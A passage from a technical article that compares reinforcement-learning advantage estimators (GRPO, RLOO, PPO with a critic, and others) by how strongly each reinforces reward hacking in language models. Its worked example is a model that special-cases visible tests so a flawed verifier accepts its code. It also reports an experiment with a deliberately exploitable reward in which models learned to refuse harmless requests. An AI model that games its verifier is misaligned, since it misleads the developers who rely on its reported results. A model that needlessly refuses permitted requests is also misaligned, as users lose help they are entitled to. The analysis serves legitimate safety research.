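On the logic puzzles, GRPO did about as well with two or three characters but much worse with eight, which was harder than anything in training. The MATH results were closer, with a gain of about two points on AIME 2024 and a loss of one point on MATH-500. In the tool-use experiment, the group-mean version also beat PPO, which averaged 21.85%. These results suggest that normalizing over the whole batch improves accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but an exploit that works on many prompts might generalize just as well.

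Outside evidence on accuracy is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite Khatri and colleagues, who found in ablations for large-scale training that batch normalization was slightly better than per-prompt normalization. They also list Liu, Liu and colleagues as third-party validation, although the two papers share an author. Those experiments, on Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, favoured combining a group mean with a batch-wide standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, found no significant difference between per-group, minibatch and no normalization in evaluation scores or in the growth of response length. Mistral still chose minibatch normalization because of the concern about very easy and very hard questions.

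The best-controlled comparison favours per-prompt normalization instead. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, kept the sampling procedure, the group-mean baseline and the optimizer the same and changed only the divisor. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths, dividing by the per-prompt standard deviation gave higher accuracy than dividing by the batch-wide one or not dividing at all. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems showed the same order on a held-out competition test, though from a single run. On a training set that the larger model had mostly solved already, the three methods differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the per-prompt method would also have spread an exploit faster.

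Xu and Wang (2026) offer a comparison closer to RLOO in *Learning to Use Tools*. They trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, and let the model call a calculator. Their "RLOO++" starts with RLOO's advantages, subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation and multiplies by 0.3. The factor of 0.3 would reduce the +30 in the example above to about +9.

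After 100 training steps, RLOO++ solved 56.8% of 1,024 new puzzles on the first attempt, and plain RLOO solved 56.6%. Given 16 attempts, RLOO++ solved 70.8% and RLOO solved 74.0%. Batch normalization made almost no difference to first-attempt performance and may have narrowed the range of puzzles the model could solve. The gap of about three points at 16 attempts could also come from chance differences between training runs, which the paper's confidence intervals do not cover.

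Xu and Wang's GRPO run collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the unstable per-group standard deviation together with the presence of uniform groups. Their own results cast doubt on the role of the standard deviation. DAPO also divides by it but discards uniform groups, and it scored highest of the methods on the first attempt, at 66.0%. The GRPO run also used a lower sampling temperature and a drift penalty ten times as strong as RLOO's, so the collapse can't be attributed to dividing by the standard deviation.

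They did not look for exploits, and Countdown would be a poor task for finding them because its verifier checks that the answer uses each number exactly once and evaluates to the target. That leaves few obvious ways to pass without solving the puzzle.

In the DAPO run, 60.7% of groups were uniform, which helps in judging how the 1,024-rollout example applies to real training. At that rate, a batch of 128 groups would have about 50 mixed ones. Even if nearly all of those were half-solved, which would make the common divisor as large as possible, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ would give a lone exploit an advantage of about +2.8, slightly more than GRPO's +2.65.

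## The case for a learned value baseline

GRPO, Dr. GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ give every token in a rollout the same advantage, apart from any penalty for drift. PPO gives each token its own advantage because its critic makes a new prediction after every token. On the delivery task, PPO can therefore give a different advantage to the point where the model starts to special-case the tests than to the reasoning before it or the routine code after it. Advocates of PPO argue that this precision stops training from reinforcing bad habits that happen to accompany a correct answer.

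### From predictions to advantages

Developers often build the critic from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The state sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before token t. With a pass/fail verifier, the critic's output, V(sₜ), estimates the probability that the verifier will accept the finished rollout. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the verifier's rewards.

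*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, notes that a critic is usually about as large as the model itself and roughly doubles the memory a run needs. GRPO needs no critic, but its group mean estimates only the value of the starting point, as Murphy points out, so it doesn't show which intermediate steps mattered.

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which measures how far one token changes the outlook:

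δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero until the last token, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1. Before the last token, the error is then the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, no future reward remains to predict, so the error is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction.

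The advantage of a token adds up its own error and all later ones, with weights that shrink with distance:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum looks. At λ = 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1, every later prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, and what remains is

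Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the verifier's reward for the whole rollout. Since V(sₜ) depends only on what came before token t, it is an ordinary baseline, and PPO with λ = 1 has the same expected update as Dr. GRPO and RLOO, leaving aside clipping and length weighting. Schulman and colleagues show that this holds however bad the critic is. With a smaller λ, the advantage also contains predictions made after the token, and these do depend on which token the model chose. The update is then less noisy, but errors in the critic can bias it.

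### One exploit, token by token

Suppose the exploit on the delivery task has already grown from 0.1% to about 2% of attempts. The critic predicts 0.02 at the prompt and throughout the reasoning that follows. It has also learned that programs with special cases for the visible tests nearly always pass, so its prediction jumps to 0.95 once the model commits to the trick. The model writes another 100 tokens and the verifier accepts the program. If this is the only success in a group of eight, the formulas give:

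| Token | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens before the choice | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.98 | +0.00 |
| 10 tokens before the choice | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.98 | +0.56 |
| The choice of the trick | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.98 | +0.93 |
| 10 tokens after the choice | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.05 | +0.00 |
| Last token | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

PPO assigns credit to the decision to exploit and the tokens that led up to it. Later tokens get almost none because the critic already predicts success by then. Setting λ = 0.95 concentrates the credit more tightly around that decision. This does not discourage the exploit, because the critic learns from the same verifier as the model. After enough special-cased programs pass, the critic correctly predicts that they will succeed.

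Two failed rollouts show the problem more clearly. In one, the model starts the trick but mistypes an expected output. With λ = 1, the tokens from the start of the trick up to the mistake each get an advantage of about −0.95, which strongly discourages fumbling the trick. In the other, the model writes the first special case, then abandons the trick and attempts a real planner, which fails. The token where it abandons the trick also gets −0.95. GRPO would give that token −0.38 if another rollout in the group passed and zero if none did.

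On average, all of these estimators train the model against turning back to honest work, because the verifier accepts the trick and rejects the planner. A good critic only makes the updates less noisy. Measured by the average squared weight, the noise after the trick begins falls from 0.95 without a baseline to about 0.05 when the critic predicts 0.95. Before the choice, where the critic predicts 0.02, the noise barely falls. An accurate critic might therefore help the model learn to carry out an exploit reliably, but it does little to help the model find one.

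### What a critic could do for honest learning

The better argument for a critic is that it could speed up honest learning in the rest of the training run, on prompts where honest work sometimes succeeds, and so leave the exploit with less relative weight. GRPO's group of eight rollouts gives only a crude estimate of the pass rate. If the true rate is 10%, all eight fail about 43% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from them. A critic can draw on thousands of rollouts for similar prompts, and with λ below 1 it can also give credit for progress in a rollout that fails at the end. For example, a planner with a sound design and one bad index could earn some credit for the design if programs with that design have tended to pass on other tasks.

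*Learning Without Critics?* (2025) supports the general point in classical reinforcement learning. It compared PPO with versions that replaced the critic with simpler baselines, including a GRPO-style group comparison. The learned critic did substantially better in every environment except CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, where the critic-free methods often did better. These tasks give a critic more to learn from than a language model's single reward at the end of a long answer, so the advantage may not carry over to language models.

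In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a learned value baseline in language models. They trained Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters with PPO, using λ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They report that the critic detects repetition, such as a model looping through the same sentences, and assigns it lower values. They argue that GRPO has difficulty distinguishing a genuinely correct response from one that reaches the right answer amid such loops, and that reinforcing the loops can make training collapse. If so, a critic might also assign lower values to other behaviour that developers don't want.

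The claim that the critic devalues repetition is plausible, but the conclusion about exploits doesn't follow. The critic in this work learned only from whether final answers were correct. It could assign a low value to repetition because repetitive responses usually fail. Special-casing usually passes, so a critic trained the same way would assign it a high value.

Even for loops, a low prediction from the critic makes the advantage of a lucky success larger at λ = 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before a loop starts and 0.1 inside it, and the response still ends with the right answer. The tokens before the loop get +0.5 and those inside it get +0.9. The model still learns to avoid loops, because nine out of ten such responses fail. The token that starts the loop gets −0.5 in those failures and +0.5 in the one success, for an average of −0.4. But this penalty comes from the verifier's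 rejections, which GRPO also uses.

The evidence for the contrast with GRPO is also thin. To support their claim that GRPO collapses, Hu and colleagues cite a community discussion of attempts to reproduce it. An early web version of the work, by Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), illustrates the critic's skill with one bad, repetitive response, colouring each token by its predicted value. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the AIME 2024 maths competition with a tenth of the training steps of DeepSeek's comparable model, which scored 47.0%. But the two runs used different data, so the critic may not explain the difference.

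The experiment was also poorly suited to finding exploits. Hu and colleagues removed problems that their rule-based checker could not easily evaluate and problems with extreme pass rates, which would exclude most tasks like the delivery task. They believed their simple reward function left no room for reward hacking.

A developer could try to make the critic discourage exploits by training it on something the verifier lacks, such as human labels for honest solutions. At λ = 1 this would have no effect on average, because the critic is then only a baseline, but at λ = 0.95 it could work. If the model solves a task honestly half the time, the critic would predict 0.5 before the trick and 0 after it. With 100 tokens remaining, choosing the trick would then get an advantage of about −0.49, even if the verifier later accepted the program. However, the last few tokens would still get almost +1,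 and the developer would need a reliable way to recognize honest solutions, which could be put directly in the reward instead.

### Lag and bias

The worked example assumes that the critic's predictions stay accurate as the model changes. If the exploit spreads quickly, the critic may still predict 0.02 when half of all attempts already use it. At λ = 1, choosing the exploit then gets an advantage of +0.98 instead of the +0.5 that an accurate baseline would give. *What Broke & Why* warns about this kind of failure, in which the critic's predictions drift and the advantages drift with them.

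A lagging critic keeps the exploit's advantage high for longer, but at λ = 1 this does not by itself make the exploit grow faster, because failed attempts get only −0.02 instead of −0.5. It does make the updates noisier, raising the average squared weight from 0.25 to 0.48. The noise is easiest to see when all eight rollouts in a group pass, because GRPO then makes no update while PPO with a lagging critic still reinforces all eight. In any single step, PPO's updates reinforce whichever wording or version of the exploit the model happened to sample, so they could narrow the range of outputs without making the exploit itself more likely on average.

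PPO also updates on groups in which every rollout fails. On the delivery task this hardly matters while the critic predicts 0.02, since each token in a failed rollout gets an advantage of only −0.02. But a critic that relied too heavily on other coding tasks might predict 0.5 at the prompt, and every honest planner that failed would then get −0.5 at first. Penalizing those failures would favor special-casing, as it does under the original REINFORCE++, but the accepted exploits would get a smaller push, so the average update at λ = 1 would not change. Many PPO implementations then rescale advantages over the whole batch, which makes the step larger when successes are scarce, as under REINFORCE++.

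With λ below 1, critic errors no longer cancel, and they can work for or against an exploit. Take the same rollout, with 100 tokens left after the choice, and λ = 0.95:

- If the critic doesn't yet know that the trick passes, it predicts 0.02 until the end. The verifier's reward then reaches the choice with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the decision to exploit gets almost no credit.
- If the critic has learned from other tasks that the trick passes, it predicts 0.95 even on a task where hidden tests catch it. The choice gets about +0.92 although the verifier rejects the program. At λ = 1 it would get −0.02.

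An uninformed critic slows the exploit's growth, but it may slow legitimate solutions even more. If writing a real planner takes 1,000 tokens after the key idea, the reward has effectively zero weight at that idea. An overconfident critic could spread a trick to prompts where the trick has never worked, at least until the critic learns from the rejections.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a bias of this kind in practice. They trained models to reason at length about competition maths, starting the critic from a reward model, as was common. The reward model had been trained to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it therefore predicted more and more reward as an answer grew, whether or not the answer was good. With λ = 0.95, those increases added up to a positive advantage for early tokens. The models'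 answers became much shorter and their accuracy fell, although the verifier did not take length into account.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by training the critic on the starting model's outputs before reinforcement learning began, and by using λ = 1 for critic training. The two changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. The original failure shows that a critic can change both what a model learns and how fast. A drift towards short outputs would presumably favour five if-statements over a full planner, and a critic with the opposite error might favour the planner.

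They still recommend λ = 0.95 for the model's own updates, and argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias there. The analysis by Schulman and colleagues contradicts this, and seems right. The argument shows that the prediction PPO subtracts at each token adds no bias, but the critic's predictions for later tokens remain in the formula and can add bias.

The choice of λ can matter more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the two on maths problems using a smaller DeepSeek model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it at λ = 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reports faster and steadier learning with λ = 1. An experiment that found fewer exploits under PPO would be hard to interpret without knowing λ, since PPO at 0.95 might have learned less of everything.

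### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with PPO. They sampled 256 continuations from intermediate steps of the model's solutions and took the share that reached the correct answer as each step's true value. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of that value less than half the time at first, and about 65% of the time by the end of training. It often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never recovered, and low values to promising ones.

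The critic did even worse at comparing alternatives. For most of the training, it picked the best of five possible next steps at close to the chance rate of one in five. The usual summary statistic did not reveal this, because the critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards across the experiments, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic.

These results make the clean jump from 0.02 to 0.95 look optimistic, but perhaps not impossible. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so the five options were often nearly equal and hard to rank. Starting to special-case the tests changes that chance enormously, which may make it easier for the critic to detect. But the critic's errors grew as a solution went on, and the exploit appears late in the solution. The critic also has few examples to learn from while the exploit is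 rare. At one exploit per 1,000 rollouts, a training step of 256 rollouts contains one only about a quarter of the time, even if every prompt is as easy to exploit as the delivery task.

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness, which they call the tail effect. Over long reasoning traces, a critic's predictions separated correct from incorrect answers only near the end. If the same happened with an exploit, the critic's prediction might rise only when the model wrote the final program, even if the model had chosen the exploit pages earlier. With λ = 1, all the reasoning up to that point would get an advantage of +0.98, much as it gets a uniform advantage under Dr. GRPO.

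The alternative keeps a critic but has it predict only the chance of success given the prompt, which is easier to learn than a value for each token. Every token then gets R − V(prompt). On 200 held-out prompts, the critic's outputs rose with the measured pass rates, and a 1.5-billion-parameter critic was good enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model. If the critic predicts 0.02, a lone exploit gets +0.98 on every token, so most of the case for judging individual tokens disappears, but the benefit of learning from other prompts remains.

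### PPO and GRPO side by side

Wang and colleagues also compared the algorithms' accuracy on five maths benchmarks, starting from two distilled DeepSeek models. The averages were:

| Method | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

The smaller model performed slightly worse after PPO than before it. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues stopped their PPO runs at 500 steps because performance was collapsing. Even if an exploit had spread more slowly in those runs, that would have been a poor reason to prefer PPO. The gaps at 7 billion parameters are small enough that tuning could explain them.

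VinePPO gives better support for precise credit. It replaces the critic with nine extra continuations sampled from each reasoning step and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on competition and grade-school maths, and reached higher test accuracy at a given training accuracy. This suggests that better credit helps a model learn methods that carry over to new problems. But better credit would also help an exploit. Nine continuations sampled just after the first special case would nearly all pass, so VinePPO would credit the trick more reliably than a critic does.

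No published experiment seems to compare how often models trained with PPO and with GRPO exploit the same flawed verifier. The closest evidence comes from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which studies language-model agents acting as competing firms in a simulated market. Its main experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. To check whether the results depended on the group-mean baseline, the researchers retrained a small Qwen model using PPO with a learned value function, and concluded that it learned the same things as under GRPO.

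In one variation, which resembles the growth of a rare rewarded behaviour, the researchers replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a rival's cheating with a price war and gave the model credit for it. Over the last ten iterations, price wars made up 58% and 56% of the model's own responses to cheating in the two PPO runs, and the model had learned the same response under GRPO. The learned baseline did not stop the behaviour from growing from about a tenth of responses to more than half. However, a price war is a legitimate move in this game, and the critic's task was easier than it would be in coding. The critic made one prediction per decision, from the prompt alone, and its predictions explained 97% of the variance in the returns.

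## The case for keeping group normalization

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward, but it also shrinks large ones. In a group of eight, no rollout can get an advantage above √7, or about 2.65, whatever its reward. *CARE What Fails* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, reports that in general the advantage of a lone high reward grows roughly with the square root of the group's size.

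Dr. GRPO and RLOO have no such cap. Suppose the delivery task gave one point per parcel delivered, and a bug let one program record 10,000 false deliveries. If the other seven programs delivered nothing, RLOO would give that program an advantage of +10,000, while GRPO would give it +2.65. Exploits sometimes score far higher than honest work, and group normalization limits how strongly training can reinforce them.

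### An experiment with one rewarded phrase

The main evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that trained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately wrote an exploitable reward:

- +5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request"
- +1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot"
- −1 for everything else

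Responses longer than 15 words also lost 0.5 for every five additional words. The reward did not depend on the image or the question, so the best strategy was to refuse every request, including harmless ones.

A much larger Qwen model then judged the trained models' answers to 500 prompts. It counted needless refusals and generic templates as hacking, but not correct refusals of risky requests. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% under GRPO and 67% to 68% under RLOO. Under DAPO it fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the largest.

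The researchers concluded that RLOO reinforces shortcuts efficiently while GRPO dilutes them. The higher rate under RLOO is some evidence against GRPO's critics. The researchers recommend combining GRPO with a larger model, cleaner data and a reliably verified reward, but doubt that any one of these is enough.

The DAPO result weakens the case for GRPO just as much. Swift's *DAPO* guide lists changes to clipping, sampling and the treatment of long responses, but DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage formula. The experiment's listed settings include only one of these changes, which is to give equal weight to each token instead of each response. Yet the smallest model hacked about as often under DAPO as under RLOO. The researchers call GRPO the most resistant algorithm throughout, but DAPO's hacking rate for the largest model is lower than any of GRPO's.

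The similar rates for RLOO at all three sizes and for DAPO at the smallest may also reflect a ceiling. Refusing a risky request doesn't count as hacking, so if about two-thirds of the evaluation prompts were harmless, a model that refused every request would have a hacking rate of about 67%. The researchers report near-total collapse into the template in their worst runs. If there was a ceiling, RLOO had finished learning the exploit when training stopped, after only two passes over 500 prompts (8,000 rollouts), and GRPO might have been partway there.

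It is also unclear whether the exploit was rare at the start. The appendices give no starting rate for the phrase and mention no repeated runs with different random seeds. The phrase is a standard refusal, and the preparatory fine-tuning in the study's other experiments included short refusals of risky requests. If the model already used the phrase on risky prompts, it only had to learn to use it on harmless ones too, which is easier than discovering an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts.

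### The effect of reward scale

All the runs used groups of eight, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a drift-penalty coefficient of 0.04. Equal learning rates look like a careful control, but they don't produce equal steps. RLOO's advantages grow in proportion to the gap between high and low rewards, while GRPO's don't change. The gap here was 6 between the phrase and a short ordinary answer, compared with 1 for a pass/fail verifier:

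| Rollout, in a group of eight | GRPO, either gap | RLOO, gap of 1 | RLOO, gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone success | +2.65 | +1.00 | +6.00 |
| Success in a half-solved group | +1.00 | +0.57 | +3.43 |
| Lone success relative to half-solved | 2.65 times | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |

When the rewards for success and failure differ by 6, RLOO's advantages are 2.3 to 3.4 times as large as GRPO's. With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, they are 0.38 to 0.57 times as large. RLOO's advantages become larger than GRPO's once the difference exceeds 2.65 if only one sample in the group succeeds, or 1.75 if half of them do. The delivery task uses a reward of 1 or 0, so GRPO would reinforce the special-casing program more strongly than RLOO would.

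The length penalty widened the real gap further. An ordinary 65-word answer loses another 5 points and scores −6, 11 below the phrase. If seven such answers appear beside one exact refusal, RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of +11.

The last row of the table does not depend on the gap, because multiplying every reward by six multiplies every RLOO advantage by six. GRPO still gives the lone success more relative weight than RLOO does. The higher hacking rate under RLOO could therefore result from larger steps.

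The scale of the rewards also affected the relative strength of the drift penalty. According to Swift's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)* guide, GRPO adds this penalty to the training loss after normalizing the rewards, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward itself. In a half-solved group with a reward gap of 6, the standard deviation is 3, so GRPO divides the reward differences by 3 but leaves the penalty unchanged. Relative to the reward, the same coefficient of 0.04 is therefore three times as strong under GRPO as under RLOO. With a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so GRPO's penalty is at most half as strong as RLOO's.

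Changing the learning rate would not correct this difference, because the learning rate multiplies both the reward term and the penalty. But neither penalty was strong enough to prevent the exploit. If the phrase started at one in a million responses, the penalty for always writing it would be about 0.04 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.55 points, under RLOO. Under GRPO it would be at most the equivalent of 1.7 points, well below the gain of 6. A stronger penalty could delay the collapse, but it would have to be several times stronger to outweigh the gain.

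### What the optimizer cancels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and that tiny advantages can make updates vanish. How far this applies depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, tripling all the advantages triples the step.

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and scales the step by the first divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient in a run is three times as large, the numerator and denominator both triple, and the step stays almost the same. Adam would therefore largely cancel a constant difference in gradient scale between RLOO and GRPO.

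Sudden changes don't cancel as well, because the two averages cover different numbers of updates. In a common configuration, the gradient's average covers about 10 updates and the squared gradient's about 1,000. If a parameter's gradient has been steady for a long time, then becomes ten times as large and stays there, the step grows to about five times its usual size within 20 updates and is still about three times its usual size after 100. If the squared gradient's average covers only about 20 updates, the step never rises more than about 11% above its usual size.

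This matters for the refusal experiment because reward differences could grow suddenly during an RLOO run. When one response in a group contained "sorry" and the other seven were short answers without it, the reward gap was 2. The first exact refusal would raise that gap to 6. GRPO would give the best response +2.65 in both cases, so its cap could make training steadier even with Adam.

Many developers also use gradient clipping, which shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* uses a limit of 1.0 in its GRPO runs. If GRPO produced a gradient of length 0.5 and RLOO one of 1.5, this limit would reduce the difference from threefold to twofold. It would almost completely stop a sudden surge if ordinary gradients were already near 1.0, but if they were usually around 0.05, a surge could still reach 20 times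 the usual length.

Evidence from other reward schemes also suggests that the size of the advantages is a poor guide to how fast a model learns. When Weng and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation in a diagnostic run, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. If the rewards were between 0 and 1, as in their examples, this change cut the advantages at least in half. The optimizer may have cancelled the reduction, and the model may have benefited because trivial differences in quality were no longer scaled up into large ones. *Magistral*'s finding that three normalization schemes gave similar results also fits this explanation.

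The appendices of the refusal experiment don't specify the optimizer or a clipping limit. If the experiment used Adam, a constant difference in scale probably explains little of the gap between RLOO and GRPO. The drift penalty, sudden changes in scale and differences in relative weight would then be more likely explanations.

### When the exploit pays more than honest work

The best argument for group normalization is that it stops a task from getting more weight just because its rewards are larger, which neither Adam nor a lower learning rate does. Suppose the model trains on the delivery task, where a passing program earns 6 points, and on an ordinary task where an honest solution earns 1. RLOO gives a lone exploit on the first task an advantage of +6 and a lone honest solution on the second +1, while GRPO gives both +2.65.

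If the model solves the ordinary task half the time, the exploit gets 10.5 times the advantage of an honest solution under RLOO, but only 2.65 times under GRPO. If both tasks are worth 1 point, the ratio under RLOO falls to 1.75. In groups of eight, GRPO therefore gives a lone exploit less relative weight than RLOO when the exploit's reward is more than about 1.5 times the honest solution's, and more relative weight when it is below that.

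The refusal experiment probably contained a version of this effect. Groups with an exact refusal and several long answers had a much wider spread of rewards than groups whose responses differed only slightly. RLOO weighted groups in proportion to this spread, while GRPO put both kinds on the same scale. This could be what the researchers mean by dilution, and it would favour GRPO at any learning rate.

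Pass/fail verifiers already put every prompt on the same scale, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Weng and colleagues describe dividing by the standard deviation as often reasonable for such rewards, but a choice that is reasonable for learning honest solutions may not protect against exploits. Where rewards vary widely, a developer can also limit them directly. Capping the delivery score at the number of parcels in the order would remove the bug's 10,000-point reward without adding GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts.

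### Requirements of a fair comparison

When runs are compared only on accuracy at an early step, a difference in learning rate alone can look like a difference between algorithms. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that PPO with a higher learning rate reached higher accuracy sooner, but with larger fluctuations, and that the model's choices narrowed earlier.

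In their comparison of training tricks, Liu and colleagues attribute a benefit of using the batch-wide standard deviation to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If they are right, a lower learning rate or tighter clipping might provide some of that benefit without changing the estimator.

A fair test would therefore run each estimator at several learning rates, record exploits and honest accuracy throughout, and compare runs at equal honest accuracy. If two runs both solve 60% of the held-out tasks honestly, but one special-cases 5% of them and the other 15%, the first is better, even if it took more steps. The test would also need to match the strength of the drift penalty relative to the reward and repeat the runs with different seeds.

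*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) adjusted the learning rate in preliminary runs to get the most stable reward curves. This is a sensible way to make training work, but an exploit can also produce a smooth, rising reward. Researchers comparing exploit growth should therefore choose learning rates by honest accuracy on tasks outside the training set.

The refusal experiment can't provide this comparison because it never rewarded honest answers to harmless questions. A simpler check would be to divide all its rewards by six and repeat the runs. GRPO's advantages would stay the same, while RLOO's advantages for the phrase against short ordinary answers would fall to +1.00 and +0.57. Also dividing RLOO's drift-penalty coefficient by six would preserve the balance between reward and penalty. If RLOO then hacked no more than GRPO, the original difference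 came from scale. If its hacking rate barely changed, the optimizer was already cancelling the scale, and something else made RLOO more vulnerable.

### Rankings across model sizes

Even the best-controlled comparison might not apply to a larger model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same software and data. On grade-school maths at 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant came first with 58.0%. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, scored 38.7%, the lowest of the five methods that were also tested at 7 billion. At 7 billion, SimPO had the highest score of those five, at 85.8%.

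The reversal makes it risky to recommend GRPO for a large model based on its good results on a small one. In the refusal experiment, DAPO similarly moved from nearly tied for worst to best. But RLOO had a higher hacking rate than GRPO at all three model sizes, from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Li's study doesn't test whether its results would hold in other settings. It measured accuracy, did not include RLOO, and ran the GRPO variants only at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Li also used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for all eight methods, so some of the differences could reflect how well that rate suited each one.

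Li estimates that changing the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, shifts scores by only about one percentage point. That estimate holds better for variants of one method for learning from fixed answer pairs than for GRPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO that handles each token separately scored 32.5%, while one that works with whole responses scored 19.9%. A third variant collapsed to 0.15%, with clipping affecting most of its updates. These large differences make it more plausible that DAPO's results differed from GRPO's in the refusal experiment because of its token weighting rather than its advantage formula.

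## The case that every estimator changes only the speed

The arguments so far mostly concern how strongly an estimator reinforces a rare exploit. A more sceptical position is that an estimator can change only that strength. On this view, every estimator raises a prompt's pass rate when rewards are pass/fail, and estimators differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. An exploit that the verifier always accepts would therefore eventually spread under all of them. Another premise is that no rule for weighting rewards can reliably favour honest solutions, because exploits earn the same rewards.

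### One weight per prompt

Davis and Recht supply the first premise. They prove that, for a broad family of estimators, the expected update on a prompt is

κ(p) · ∇p

Here ∇p is the gradient of the pass rate, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and κ(p) is the prompt weight, a scalar. The choice of estimator affects κ(p) but not ∇p. The family includes every estimator whose advantage depends only on whether the verifier accepted the rollout and how many of the group's other rollouts it accepted.

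The weight comes from a short derivation:

1. Take one rollout, and let s be the number of accepted rollouts among the other G − 1.
2. Call its advantage b_s if the verifier accepts it and a_s if the verifier rejects it.
3. Adding the same number to b_s and a_s does not change the expected update, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. Only the difference matters, so the rollout's expected contribution is (b_s − a_s) · ∇p.
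4. Average over s. Each of the other rollouts passes with probability p, so s has a binomial distribution.

The result is

κ(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · C(G−1, s) · pˢ (1 − p)^(G−1−s), summed from s = 0 to G − 1

where C(G−1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the other rollouts pass.

Under RLOO, an accepted rollout gets an advantage of 1 − s/(G − 1) and a rejected one gets −s/(G − 1). The difference is 1 for every s, so the weight is 1 at every pass rate. Dr. GRPO's advantages are (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, so its weight is 0.875 for groups of eight.

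Under GRPO, the difference depends on s. If all seven other rollouts fail, an accepted rollout gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and a rejected one gets 0 because the group is then uniform. If three or four of the others pass, the difference is 1.77. A prompt with a pass rate near 0 almost always has s = 0, so its weight approaches 2.65. At a pass rate of 0.5, the difference averages 1.86 over all values of s.

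| Estimator | Weight at p = 0.001 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| REINFORCE++, batch mean | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 2.64 | 1.86 | 1.4 |
| GRPO, unlimited group | 31.6 | 2.00 | 15.8 |

The REINFORCE++ row assumes that the batch's standard deviation stays at 0.5. If it changes, both weights in the row change together.

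With groups of eight, GRPO weights rare successes at most about 1.4 times as heavily as half-solved prompts. The ratio is below the 1.5 for a lone success against an exactly half-solved group because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 produces such a group only 27% of the time. Its other mixed groups have smaller standard deviations, which raises the prompt's average weight. With groups of 64, the ratio is about 4.

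The weight is also the slope of the objective that the algorithm maximizes. With a constant weight, the objective is p itself. GRPO with an infinitely large group has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), so its objective is 2 arcsin √p. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the accepted answers and averages over them, has an objective close to log p, whose slope is 1/p.

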